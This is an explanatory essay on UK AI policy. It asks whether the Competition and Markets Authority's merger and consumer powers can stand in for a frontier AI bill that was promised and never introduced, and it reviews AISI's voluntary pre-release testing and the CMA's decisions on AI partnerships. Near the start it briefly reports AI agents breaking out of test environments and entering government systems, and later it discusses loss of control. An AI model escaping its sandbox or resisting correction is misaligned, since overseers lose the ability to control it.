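# Can UK competition law stand in for the missing frontier AI bill?

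## What did the UK plan to require of frontier AI developers, and where does the plan stand?

The United Kingdom has no law written specifically for the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Labour Party promised one in its 2024 election manifesto and won the election, but had introduced no bill by December 2026. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK regulator for competition and much of consumer law, has legally enforceable powers over some of these companies, which Parliament gave it to keep markets competitive and ensure customers are treated fairly. How far those powers can substitute for the missing bill depends on what the bill was meant to do and what the CMA may lawfully do.

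Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. One such model can write software, explain a medical scan and operate a computer on its user's behalf, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job each. The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet, so a British law on frontier AI would mostly regulate foreign firms. The case for such a law is that the models might cause harm, either because people misuse them or because they act without instruction. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warned that frontier models are "advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks". It noted that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had already broken out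 of test environments and got into government systems.

The CMA, which opened in 2014, is a government department without a minister at its head. Ministers can give it a general steer on priorities, but they do not decide its cases. The CMA can compel companies to hand over documents, block mergers, order firms to change how they trade, and fine companies up to a tenth of their worldwide turnover. Since January 2025 it has also been able to set binding rules for a few very large technology firms under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act).

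Competition law governs how firms may gain and use market power, which is roughly the ability to raise prices or let quality fall without losing many customers. It forbids rivals to fix prices and dominant firms to abuse their position, and it allows a regulator to stop mergers that would leave buyers with too little choice. If a large cloud company wanted to buy an AI developer, the CMA would ask whether other developers could still rent computing power on fair terms and whether customers would end up paying more. It would not ordinarily consider in a merger inquiry whether the developer's next model could help someone attack a power station.

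### Testing by consent

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does study that question. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Labour renamed it in February 2025. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament, that it had more than 100 technical specialists.

Developers give AISI's staff access to a model shortly before its release, sometimes with the usual safeguards switched off so that the testers can see what the model can do without them. The staff set it tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network or solving biology problems relevant to making a weapon. They also try to get round the safeguards, and then tell the developer what they found. In 2024 AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way before its release,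 looking at biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of the safeguards. Anthropic still decided what to fix and when to release the model.

All of this depends on the developer's agreement. AISI cannot demand access to a model, choose which version it sees, insist on more time or delay a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the absence of statutory powers for model access, of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop.

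Even AISI's existing access to models is not fully settled. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent several weeks working with the developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The effort succeeded, and by then AISI was testing the newest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But a regulator with a legal right to see the models would not have had to negotiate with developers and a foreign government to keep its access. Narayan did not say what had put the access in doubt.

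Developers also have a good deal of control over what the public learns from outside checks. At a hearing on 30 November, Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, complained to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne published the transcript the same day as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham, who had no power over the redactions to cite, answered by describing his conversations with the companies.

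### What the bill would have added

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government never introduced a bill, so the details come from ministers' remarks and press reports. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said at a Financial Times conference in November 2024 that the voluntary testing agreements would become legally binding and that AISI would become an arm's-length body, independent of ministers. The Guardian reported in 2025 that the bill would have required developers to hand over their large models to AISI for testing.

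These elements would have served different purposes. Making the agreements binding would have stopped developers from withdrawing, though it might also have frozen the terms. If a company had agreed to provide two weeks' access to a nearly finished model, the law would have secured only that. A general duty to hand over models could have gone further and covered developers that had never signed an agreement. Independence addresses the government's own conduct. AISI sits inside government and has no statute of its own, and the ministers who oversee AI safety often also want AI companies to invest in Britain. An institute outside their control would find it easier to publish an awkward result.

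None of those accounts describes a licence for frontier models or a power to forbid a release. To match the bill as reported, a substitute would therefore have to guarantee that testers independent of both the company and ministers can examine a model before its public release, which is a fairly modest standard. The business committee's ten gaps, set out two years after Kyle spoke, cover much more.

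### From the King's Speech of 2024 to the Manchester Compact

The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's planned laws for the new session of Parliament, said that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. The list of bills published with the speech included none on AI. In November, Kyle said that legislation would follow in 2025.

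The bill was delayed twice that year. In February the Guardian reported that ministers had put it back until at least the summer because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration, which was hostile to AI regulation. In June it reported that the short bill had been dropped in favour of a "comprehensive" one, which would cover copyright as well as safety and would have to wait for the next parliamentary session. Aligning with Washington was a reason to regulate less, whereas adding copyright made the bill larger and harder to pass, since the government was already fighting the House of Lords over the issue. The next session opened in May 2026 with a King's Speech that contained neither a short nor a comprehensive AI bill.

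By the autumn Burnham was Prime Minister and the pressure had grown. On 22 September, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that the UK had not signed a Finnish-led declaration supporting human control of AI and mandatory measures before release. The next day Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

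At Labour's conference, however, Narayan sounded much less open to a bill. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he claimed that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

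The legal half of this argument is weak. In remarks to Tech Policy Press, which Breese quotes, John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that the minister was "overstating the position under English law": a developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil suit from the owners, which is not the same as a prohibition on training. Even if building frontier models in Britain were banned, the ban would do nothing about the bill's target, the frontier models that people in Britain use. The models that AISI tests come mostly from companies that train them abroad. When Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London for copying its photographs, it dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence that any of the training took place in the UK.

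Within days Narayan changed his tone again. On 12 October he said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but this was a request because AISI has no power to stop a release.

The government did move forward with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. On 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause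 much more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Yet on Smith's account, a developer comes within the bill when an energy company or data centre relies on its model, which makes the developer a critical supplier. A model that no essential service uses could therefore fall outside the bill even if it were just as dangerous. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

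Six days later Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. The committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026) records that he began by confirming that an AI-enabled cyberattack had struck the Department for Work and Pensions the previous Friday. He then read from a letter in which AISI stressed its uncertainty but told him that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that AISI judged current safety methods to have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

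Burnham responded by proposing an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which he wants to negotiate while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for it: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check that developers are managing those risks; and AI must serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. In the hearing, Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, which goes further than the 2024 bill seems to have envisaged. The release does not say whether the compact would be binding, and in the meantime it offers AISI's testing to companies as a service.

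The best account of Burnham's position on a dedicated AI bill is a paraphrase in Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Asked about such a bill, he indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation. He also accepted that the cyber bill does not fully deal with the wider challenges of AI. The government has set no timetable for a bill. If Burnham wants the compact agreed first, a bill is unlikely before 2028, because the G20 summit at which he hopes for agreement is in November 2027. He acknowledged, however, that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner.

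### Three meanings of "substitute"

With the bill this far off, people may say that the CMA is a substitute for it and mean quite different things.

There is little sign that ministers have decided to use the CMA instead of passing a law. Neither Narayan's October statement nor the Prime Minister's Office release of 30 November mentions the CMA, although both describe at some length what the government is doing about AI risk. The closest ministers have come is the government's November reply to Parliament's human rights committee, which had called for comprehensive AI legislation. According to Business Quarter, the government stressed the continuing role of existing specialist regulators. That general preference falls well short of naming the CMA as the regulator for frontier safety.

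They may mean that the CMA stands in by default. Without a frontier AI bill, it is among the few British bodies, along with the data protection and online safety regulators, that can already give binding orders to some of these companies, whether or not any minister planned it. Narayan came close to this idea when he promised in the Cabinet Office release to "use every power at our disposal", but he did not say whose powers he meant. The CMA's powers are set by statute, and it would hold them even if it never opened a case with any bearing on safety.

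Or they may mean that the CMA's powers can achieve roughly what the bill would have achieved. No minister has claimed this in any of these statements. It is also by far the hardest of the three to establish, because the CMA's main legal duty is to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. To match even the modest bill of 2024, the CMA would need the power to make a developer give an unreleased model to independent testers because the model might be dangerous, even when the developer has broken no competition rule and has no merger to clear.

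## May the CMA pursue safety at all?

Parliament gave the CMA one general duty, in section 25 of the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*. The CMA "must seek to promote competition, both within and outside the United Kingdom ...". The duty took effect in April 2014. Parliament has since told the CMA to bear in mind the need to act as soon as reasonably practicable, but it has not added safety to section 25.

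The wording requires the CMA to promote competition because doing so benefits consumers. A duty simply to benefit consumers would have given it much more room to pursue safety, since a rule that made frontier models safer would benefit consumers even if it had nothing to do with competition.

The duty does not govern everything the CMA does, however. According to the explanatory notes to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, the CMA may sometimes act where this would not promote competition, for instance when deciding appeals over changes to energy codes. The duty also does not restrict its consumer functions, such as enforcing the law against misleading sales practices. But these functions have their own purposes, and none gives the CMA a general power to deal with dangerous technology.

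Under a basic rule of public law, a public body may use a power only for the purpose for which Parliament gave it. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied the rule to a minister in *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), holding that he had to use his discretion to promote the policy and objects of the Act that conferred it. A good motive does not make an improper use of power lawful. In *Wheeler v Leicester City Council* (1985), the Lords ruled against a council that had banned a rugby club from a public ground after some of its players toured South Africa under apartheid. The council was entitled to oppose apartheid, but the club had done nothing wrong and the council could not use its control of the ground to punish it. If the CMA blocked a merger purely because it thought the merged company's models would endanger the public, the merging companies could make much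 the same complaint.

The CMA can therefore pursue safety only where safety forms part of competition or of consumer protection.

### Safety as part of quality

There is a good argument that the CMA's duty to promote competition often covers safety, because firms compete on quality as well as price, and safety is part of the quality of most products. A bank that wants an AI model to answer customers' questions will prefer one that does not leak account details or invent loan terms. If two developers offer such models, each has a reason to test its own thoroughly, because the bank can switch. If one developer buys the other, that reason weakens, and the bank may end up with a less safe model at the same price. The CMA could object to such a merger within its existing duty, just as it might object to one that made broadband slower.

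The CMA has made parts of this argument itself. In *The Competition and Markets Authority's response to government's White Paper* (2023), which addressed plans for AI regulation, it wrote that firms in a well-functioning market should have the right incentives to choose an appropriate level of security and testing, since customers can leave if a product falls short. It went further in its *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024), arguing that effective competition gives developers of foundation models the right conditions to improve their models' "accuracy, reliability, and safety". Foundation models, which include frontier models, are large models that developers train on vast amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks.

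The argument also gives the CMA a reason to care about disclosure, because firms can compete on safety only if buyers can tell which model is safer. One organisation told the CMA that effective competition requires standard benchmarks, which are expensive to build and which firms may have little incentive to share. In its reply to the white paper, the CMA suggested that remedies in competition or consumer cases might lead firms to give auditors and regulators information about their AI systems, or to carry out and publish risk assessments. Such remedies come fairly close to the testing that the frontier AI bill was meant to secure, but the CMA would first need a case in which to impose them.

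The argument's weakness is that the CMA would compare a product's safety with the level that competition would have produced, which may still be too low. If ten developers compete fiercely and all sell models that can help someone build a biological weapon, nobody has reduced competition, so the CMA has nothing to correct.

### Three kinds of harm

The quality argument works best when the person harmed is the customer. If a chatbot tells a man with chest pains to take an antacid and go to bed, that advice is a defect in a service he received as a consumer. A rival could win him over with a more careful chatbot, and consumer law protects him in the meantime. *AI Foundation Models* (CMA, 2023) explains that this law covers "free" services as well as paid ones. A business that contracts to supply digital content to a consumer must also ensure that the content is of satisfactory quality, even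 if another company built the underlying model.

The man can hardly judge a chatbot's medical knowledge before he relies on it, so competition alone may do little for him. The CMA acknowledged that it might have to intervene where consumers cannot assess how a product works or how secure it is. It even considered misuse by outsiders when it investigated Amazon and Google over fake reviews, asking whether the companies' AI detection systems were robust enough against people trying to get round them. But the people those reviews might mislead were the companies' own users.

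If a criminal gang rents a model and uses it to break into a hospital's computer network, the customer has got what it wanted and would see a safeguard that made the model refuse as a defect. The patients whose operations the hospital has to cancel have no contract with the developer, so they cannot punish it by switching to a rival. Honest customers may not demand the safeguard either, since it mainly protects other people and will occasionally block their own legitimate requests. More competition could make matters worse if a rival wins business by refusing fewer requests.

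Some customers do care about strangers. A hospital might avoid a developer whose models criminals like to use, just as some shoppers pay more for free-range eggs. Where enough buyers feel this way, protecting outsiders becomes part of a product's quality, and the CMA could take it into account. But the CMA would need evidence that buyers choose on this basis, and it could protect outsiders only to the extent that buyers care about them.

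Loss of control, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it, raises a different problem because almost nobody wants it, including the developer. On a small scale, it is a defect in the product, and a company whose AI agent deletes its files will look for another supplier. On a large scale, it could harm everyone, including customers who had already switched to a safer developer.

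The market would underprovide safety here because most of the people a safeguard protects are not the developer's customers. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard costs £10 million and prevents an expected £100 million of harm, which would otherwise fall evenly on the British population. If one person in a hundred is a customer of the developer, its customers together gain only £1 million from the safeguard. They will not pay £10 million for it, however well the market works, even though the country would be £90 million better off.

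A developer may also lose control of a model before releasing it, during training or while its own staff are using it. The model has no customers at that point, so the quality argument barely applies. This gap is awkward because the bill, as reported, was meant to let testers examine models before release.

The patients and other bystanders could be counted as consumers, since everyone in Britain buys something, but the CMA could order a developer to protect them only if it showed that they were suffering from a lack of competition. In the cases of the hospital and the runaway model, it usually could not show this. The CMA has accepted a broader view of consumers for climate change. Under its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements, when it considers whether competitors may agree to cut emissions, it can count the climate benefits to all UK consumers rather than only to those who buy the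 products concerned. But that guidance is about which voluntary agreements the CMA will leave alone, not what it can order firms to do.

### What the CMA has said about AI safety

The CMA accepted most of these limits early on. In its March 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI, the first being "safety, security and robustness", but it gave them no new powers. The CMA replied that it acts to prevent harm to competition and consumers, which is not what people usually mean by safety, and that it looks at safety only through "these narrow lenses". It contrasted itself with the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which takes a broader view. It also pointed out that regulators could not enforce the principles directly. They could act only where their existing duties overlapped with them.

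By then the CMA had begun a review of foundation models, for which it consulted more than 70 parties, including developers, other businesses, consumer groups and academics. In September 2023 it published its findings on competition in developing the models, their effect on competition in other markets, and consumer protection. It left safety, security, privacy, copyright and human rights to the government and other regulators.

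A short passage on safety in the report lists misuse, misinformation, bias and misalignment, by which the CMA meant that a model may act against its designers' intentions or human values. The CMA expected consumer law to help with some of these problems but thought that "wider safety regulation may be needed", for example if competition did not lead to enough investment in safety. It thus came close to admitting that its own powers cannot replace a safety law. In the summary of *AI Foundation Models* (2023), it wrote more generally that effective competition "alone is not sufficient to ensure good market outcomes".

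The CMA also recognised that safety and competition can conflict. Open-source models, which outsiders can download and modify, help smaller firms compete, but criminals can obtain them more easily and safety measures on them are harder to maintain. The CMA suggested that regulation might have to balance the two. The CMA itself would be an odd choice for that job, because its duty to promote competition gives it a standing reason to defend open models and no equally direct reason to restrict them.

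#### The principles and "accountability"

The review also produced principles for the industry. The final version of April 2024 has six: access to inputs such as data and computing power, diversity of models, choice for customers, fair dealing (no anti-competitive conduct), transparency about risks and limitations, and accountability for what the models produce. It treats switching between models as part of choice, whereas the first version, set out in Burges Salmon's *CMA report on proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets*, listed the flexibility to switch separately. The law firm Mills & Reeve points out that the principles are not legally binding in themselves.

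Accountability comes closest to safety. Several companies often stand between a model and the person using it, and each can blame the others when something goes wrong. The CMA wanted developers, and the deployers that build models into their own services, to take responsibility for what they control. A developer that rents out its model online knows how it trained the model and should tell deployers what they need to know. The deployer knows what data it has added and how its customers will use the service. A developer that releases an open-source model can publish the same information but has little control over what others do with the model.

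The CMA urged companies at every level to use good training data, to red team their models (attack them to find weaknesses) and to let users report bad outputs. It agreed that malicious users might be accountable for their own conduct, but it wanted developers and deployers to design their systems with such users in mind. A safety regulator might well ask for the same measures. But the principle sets no level of danger above which a developer should hold a model back, and it gives outside testers no right of access. A company that ignores it breaks the law only if it also breaches consumer or competition law.

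#### The web of partnerships

The CMA's publications in April 2024 were mostly about the power of the largest technology companies. In an update paper, also called *AI Foundation Models* (2024), it identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, including Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. In such deals the larger company may provide money, data or computing power, and may gain the right to distribute the developer's models, sometimes exclusively.

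The CMA feared that these companies could deny rivals the inputs they need, steer customers towards their own AI services, and use partnerships to neutralise firms that might challenge them. It recognised that independent developers may also depend on such deals to succeed. In her *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase*, Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said that the CMA had started out curious and now had "real concerns".

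In the same session Cardell described safety and security as "outside our direct remit", though she saw connections. She suggested that a plurality of models, with appropriate safeguards, would help limit the spread of harm when things go wrong. Her argument has some merit. If every hospital relied on the same model, a single flaw could affect them all, and preventing such dependence is ordinary competition work. But having several models does not stop a criminal from choosing the one with the weakest safeguards.

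Cardell also warned that safety standards, which the largest companies were heavily involved in writing, must not shut out challengers. The CMA worried about rules so burdensome that only larger firms could comply, and it wanted the government to make competition an explicit aim of its AI policy. These are reasonable concerns, but they show that a competition authority considers whom a safety rule keeps out of the market as well as whom it protects.

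In a strategic update later that month, the CMA (2024) listed safety, along with data protection, security and copyright, among the "parallel issues" on which it needed to work with other regulators. It has since turned the review into ongoing monitoring. On its *AI Foundation Models* web page, it says this work focuses on consumers, competition, investment, productivity and growth.

### The steer and the courts

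The last three items on that list would have pleased ministers. Their *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (May 2025) begins by calling economic growth the government's "primary mission". In it, they ask the CMA to consider giving priority to "pro-growth and pro-investment interventions" (quoted in Mills & Reeve's *UK government's strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority*). They also stress the importance of supporting the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The UK's growth mission* (2025). And they tell the CMA to take account of what agencies in other countries are doing and to avoid duplicating it where it deals with the problem in Britain. Since most frontier developers are American, this gives the CMA another reason to hold back.

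The steer is not binding. Greenberg Traurig's *UK Government's 2025 Strategic Priorities for the CMA* explains that the CMA should have regard to it but remains fully independent in how it works. The steer has influence because the CMA has limited staff and considerable freedom over which cases to open. It would offer little support to an official proposing a case that relied on a novel theory of AI safety and might deter an American investor. It would offer more support for a case over a chatbot that misleads its users, because it encourages the CMA to use its consumer powers to build trust and confidence.

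A future government could issue a steer that mentioned AI safety. This might change which cases the CMA chose, but not what it may lawfully do in them, because ministers cannot expand a statutory purpose by publishing a policy paper.

Judges would ultimately decide whether a wide reading of the duty is correct. Companies can challenge the CMA's competition decisions in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court. When the tribunal reviews a merger decision, it gives the CMA considerable latitude in weighing the evidence and does not decide the case afresh. But the meaning of a statute is a question of law, which the tribunal answers for itself, so the CMA would get no such latitude on whether its powers extend to the safety of people outside the market.

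The courts do allow a public body to use its powers in ways that have useful side effects. In *Westminster Corporation v London and North Western Railway* (1905), a council had the power to build public lavatories but not subways. It built lavatories under a street with an entrance on each side, so that people could also use the passage to cross. The House of Lords allowed this because the lavatories were the real purpose and the crossing was incidental. By the same reasoning, the CMA could adopt a measure that corrects a competition problem and also makes a model safer. But if it ordered a developer to hand an unreleased model to AISI and the competition problem looked like a pretext, the developer would have a strong case against the order and could cite the CMA's own reply to the white paper in support.

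## What can merger control and market investigations reach?

The CMA can stop a company from buying a frontier developer, and can order it to sell one it has already bought. AISI has no comparable power. But the CMA can use these powers only if a deal gives one business enough control over another, is big enough in Britain and threatens competition. It therefore cannot use merger control to stop a developer from building a dangerous model with its own staff and money.

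The rules are in the Enterprise Act 2002. Most companies do not have to tell the CMA about a merger in advance, so the CMA has staff who look for deals that may need investigating. It can review a deal after completion, but normally has only four months from completion or from when the main facts became public, whichever is later. In the meantime, it can order the companies to keep their businesses apart. It did so when BT agreed to rescue TalkTalk, a smaller broadband provider, for £400 million, according to Law360's *BT, TalkTalk Ordered To Pause Merger Amid CMA Probe*.

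### How a merger review works

A deal counts as a merger if it brings two businesses under common ownership or control. The law recognises three levels of control. A controlling interest usually means a majority of the votes. De facto control means an investor can determine a company's policy without a majority, perhaps because few other shareholders turn up to vote. Material influence means the investor can affect policy but not determine it. As the law firm Macfarlanes explains, an investor that moves up a level creates a new merger, which the CMA may review even if it missed the earlier one.

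Material influence can come from votes, board seats or a company's dependence on a lender or supplier. Dependence matters a good deal in AI. If a developer can get enough computing power only from one cloud company, that company may be able to shape the developer's plans without owning any of its shares.

The deal must also be big enough. The DMCC Act changed the thresholds in January 2025, and a deal now has to pass one of three tests:

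- **Turnover:** the business changing hands has UK turnover of more than £100 million a year. Until 2025 the figure was £70 million.
- **Share of supply:** the two businesses together supply or buy at least 25% of some kind of goods or services in the UK, the deal increases their share, and at least one of them has UK turnover above £10 million.
- **Hybrid test:** one business has a share of supply of at least 33% and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has some connection with the UK, such as British customers. The two need not compete with each other.

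The CMA has wide discretion over which goods or services to count, so it can sometimes reach foreign companies that earn little in Britain. It made Meta, the owner of Facebook, sell Giphy, an American library of animated images that had no UK revenue.

The CMA turns to competition only after that. In phase 1, which lasts up to 40 working days, its staff decide whether there is a realistic prospect that the deal will cause a substantial lessening of competition. If there is, and the companies do not offer an adequate solution, the case goes to a phase 2 investigation of about six months. A group of independent panel members then decides whether the deal is more likely than not to lessen competition substantially.

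The Competition and Markets Authority compares a merger with what would probably have happened without it. A merger may harm competition by removing a rival, or by giving the merged company the ability and motive to cut rivals off from something they need. For example, a company that sells both cloud services and office software might buy an AI developer and withhold its best models from competing software makers.

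Safety could count here as part of quality if the CMA had evidence that developers were competing on it and that the merger would weaken this competition. A merger might also improve safety, for example by combining two good testing teams. When the CMA chooses a remedy, it may take account of benefits such as higher quality, but only if they go to customers of the merging businesses or customers further down the chain, not to bystanders.

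If the CMA finds a substantial lessening of competition, it can prohibit the merger, require the companies to sell part of the business, or set rules for their conduct. In 2023 it blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, then approved a revised deal that gave the cloud streaming rights to a rival, Ubisoft. In December 2024 it let the mobile networks Vodafone and Three merge on condition that they upgraded their combined network over eight years. Conduct rules can last far longer than eight years. In November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *CMA recommends lifting BAE merger restrictions* (2026), the CMA recommended releasing the defence company BAE Systems from promises it had made when it bought Marconi Electronic Systems in 1999. The promises were meant to give rival contractors access to certain capabilities that BAE controlled.

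So the CMA can supervise a company closely, and for decades, after a merger. But its remedy has to address the loss of competition or the resulting harm. It could not attach an unrelated safety rule to a merger it would otherwise clear.

### Five AI partnerships

Between May 2024 and March 2025 the CMA ruled on five deals between large technology companies and AI developers. It blocked none of them. In four, it found no relevant merger situation, so it did not go on to consider the effect on competition.

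The easiest case was Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, a French developer. On 17 May 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft had not acquired material influence over Mistral. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft had bought €15 million of bonds that could convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares, and it got no board seat or special veto. Mistral had also agreed to use Microsoft's cloud and to offer its models there, but it got most of its computing power elsewhere and could sell its models through other platforms.

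Alphabet's partnership with Anthropic raised the same question with much more money at stake. Jackson's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks* (2024) reported that Google, Alphabet's main subsidiary, had received a 10% stake for $300 million in 2022 and had agreed the next year to invest up to $2 billion. Google's shares carried no votes, and it had no seat on the board. It had a right to consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) notes that other investors had the same or similar rights. The CMA also looked at Google's role as a supplier of computing power, a distributor and a source of funds, and read a large volume of internal documents. On 19 November 2024 it concluded that Google did not have material influence. Anthropic also fell short of the turnover threshold, and the CMA did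 not decide whether the share of supply test was met, because without material influence the answer would not have changed the outcome.

#### Amazon and Anthropic

The CMA did not have to decide how much influence Amazon had over Anthropic. Amazon had invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and another $2.75 billion in March 2024, through notes that could convert into non-voting shares. It was Anthropic's main cloud provider for some kinds of work and had consultation rights much like Google's. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Amazon was also entitled to hear first about any potential change of control over Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA accepted that supply agreements and consultation rights could, in some circumstances, add up to material influence.

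But the deal met neither of the thresholds for a CMA merger review. Anthropic's UK turnover in its last financial year was not above the £70 million then required. Amazon's $4 billion didn't count, because the test measures the target's UK sales. The alternative test required a combined share of supply of at least 25%. The two companies overlapped because Amazon had its own family of models, called Titan. The CMA tried various ways of describing and measuring what they both supplied, but none put their combined share at 25% or more. It closed the case on 27 September 2024.

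The result might well be different today. The turnover threshold has risen to £100 million, but the hybrid test does not require the companies to overlap. Amazon's UK turnover is far above £350 million and Anthropic has British customers, so the remaining condition would be that Amazon supplies at least 33% of some good or service in the UK. The CMA's later cloud investigation put Amazon's share of UK cloud infrastructure at between 30% and 40%. If that share is at least 33%, the CMA would have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The Alphabet decision suggests that consultation rights alone would not be enough, but the right to make a counteroffer would strengthen the case for material influence.

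#### Microsoft, Inflection and OpenAI

In the only case where the CMA went on to assess competition, Microsoft had hired almost the whole team of Inflection, the American developer of a chatbot called Pi, in March 2024 and taken a licence to its intellectual property. Inflection remained a separate company. The CMA decided in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that hiring people could be a merger. The team and its know-how were at the core of the business, and together with the licence they let Microsoft continue what Inflection had been doing. The CMA added that acquiring a team with the relevant know-how might be enough even without other assets. A large company therefore cannot count on avoiding merger control by hiring a developer's staff and leaving the company behind.

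The CMA found that the deal met the share of supply test because Microsoft and Inflection together received more than 25% of UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024, although Inflection contributed no more than 5 percentage points. It counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because it believed Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. On 4 September 2024 it cleared the deal, seeing no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition. In its view, Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and had struggled to attract more, and rivals could easily copy its attention to users' emotions if customers came to value it.

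In Microsoft/OpenAI, the CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had moved up from material influence to de facto control. It began looking into this in December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft had helped him return by hiring him and offering jobs to his staff. It formally launched the inquiry only on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) page. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) says that Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the dismissal became public, and that it was influential in Altman's return but did not drive it. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and supplied most of OpenAI's computing power, which gave it a high degree of material influence. But OpenAI had since found other investors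 and won the right to get some computing power elsewhere. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy, so there was no new merger. The CMA also could not go back to the original merger, Microsoft's 2019 investment, made when OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. It had decided not to investigate that investment, and the time limit had long since passed. ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal* reported that Joel Bamford, who signed the decision, warned that it was about jurisdiction and was not a clean bill of health.

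The four-month limit is a serious weakness when the technology changes this fast. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, it was a research company with no commercial products in Britain. By the time ChatGPT had made the partnership important, the CMA could no longer review the original investment. But Microsoft's existing influence over OpenAI helped the CMA establish jurisdiction over the Inflection deal.

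Safety hardly featured in these cases. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research and training, safety work and commercial products. It offered this as evidence of its independence from Microsoft, and the CMA had no reason to ask whether OpenAI spent enough on safety. The CMA's summary of how Pi compared with other chatbots covered general intelligence, accuracy and emotional intelligence. All three are aspects of quality, and safety could have been a fourth if the companies had competed on it.

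### Since March 2025

The CMA does not appear to have opened a merger case on any large AI investment or acquisition since the OpenAI decision, though there have been plausible candidates. In October 2025 OpenAI completed the restructuring that the CMA had noted in advance, which left Microsoft with about 27% of the new company. The next month Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic.

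The CMA may have good legal reasons for leaving these deals alone. OpenAI's restructuring ended Microsoft's right of first refusal over new computing capacity, which makes it harder to argue that Microsoft has de facto control of OpenAI. Ministers' steer probably adds to the CMA's caution, though outsiders can't tell how much.

#### The plan to change who decides

The government also wants to change who makes the final decision. At present, independent panel members decide phase 2 merger cases and market investigations, which examine a whole market instead of a single deal. Paul, Weiss' *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes* traces this arrangement to 1948. In January 2026, the Department for Business and Trade proposed that sub-committees of the CMA's board make these decisions instead, according to Ashurst's *Government consults on reforming UK competition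 regime*.

The UK government's *Refining our competition regime* argued that the change of decision-makers would make the board more involved and more accountable while keeping the CMA independent of ministers. It also proposed more certainty about which mergers the CMA may investigate, and that could matter more for AI. The CMA was able to investigate the Inflection deal because it took a flexible view of what a business is and how to measure its share. Tighter tests might prevent it from investigating the next such deal.

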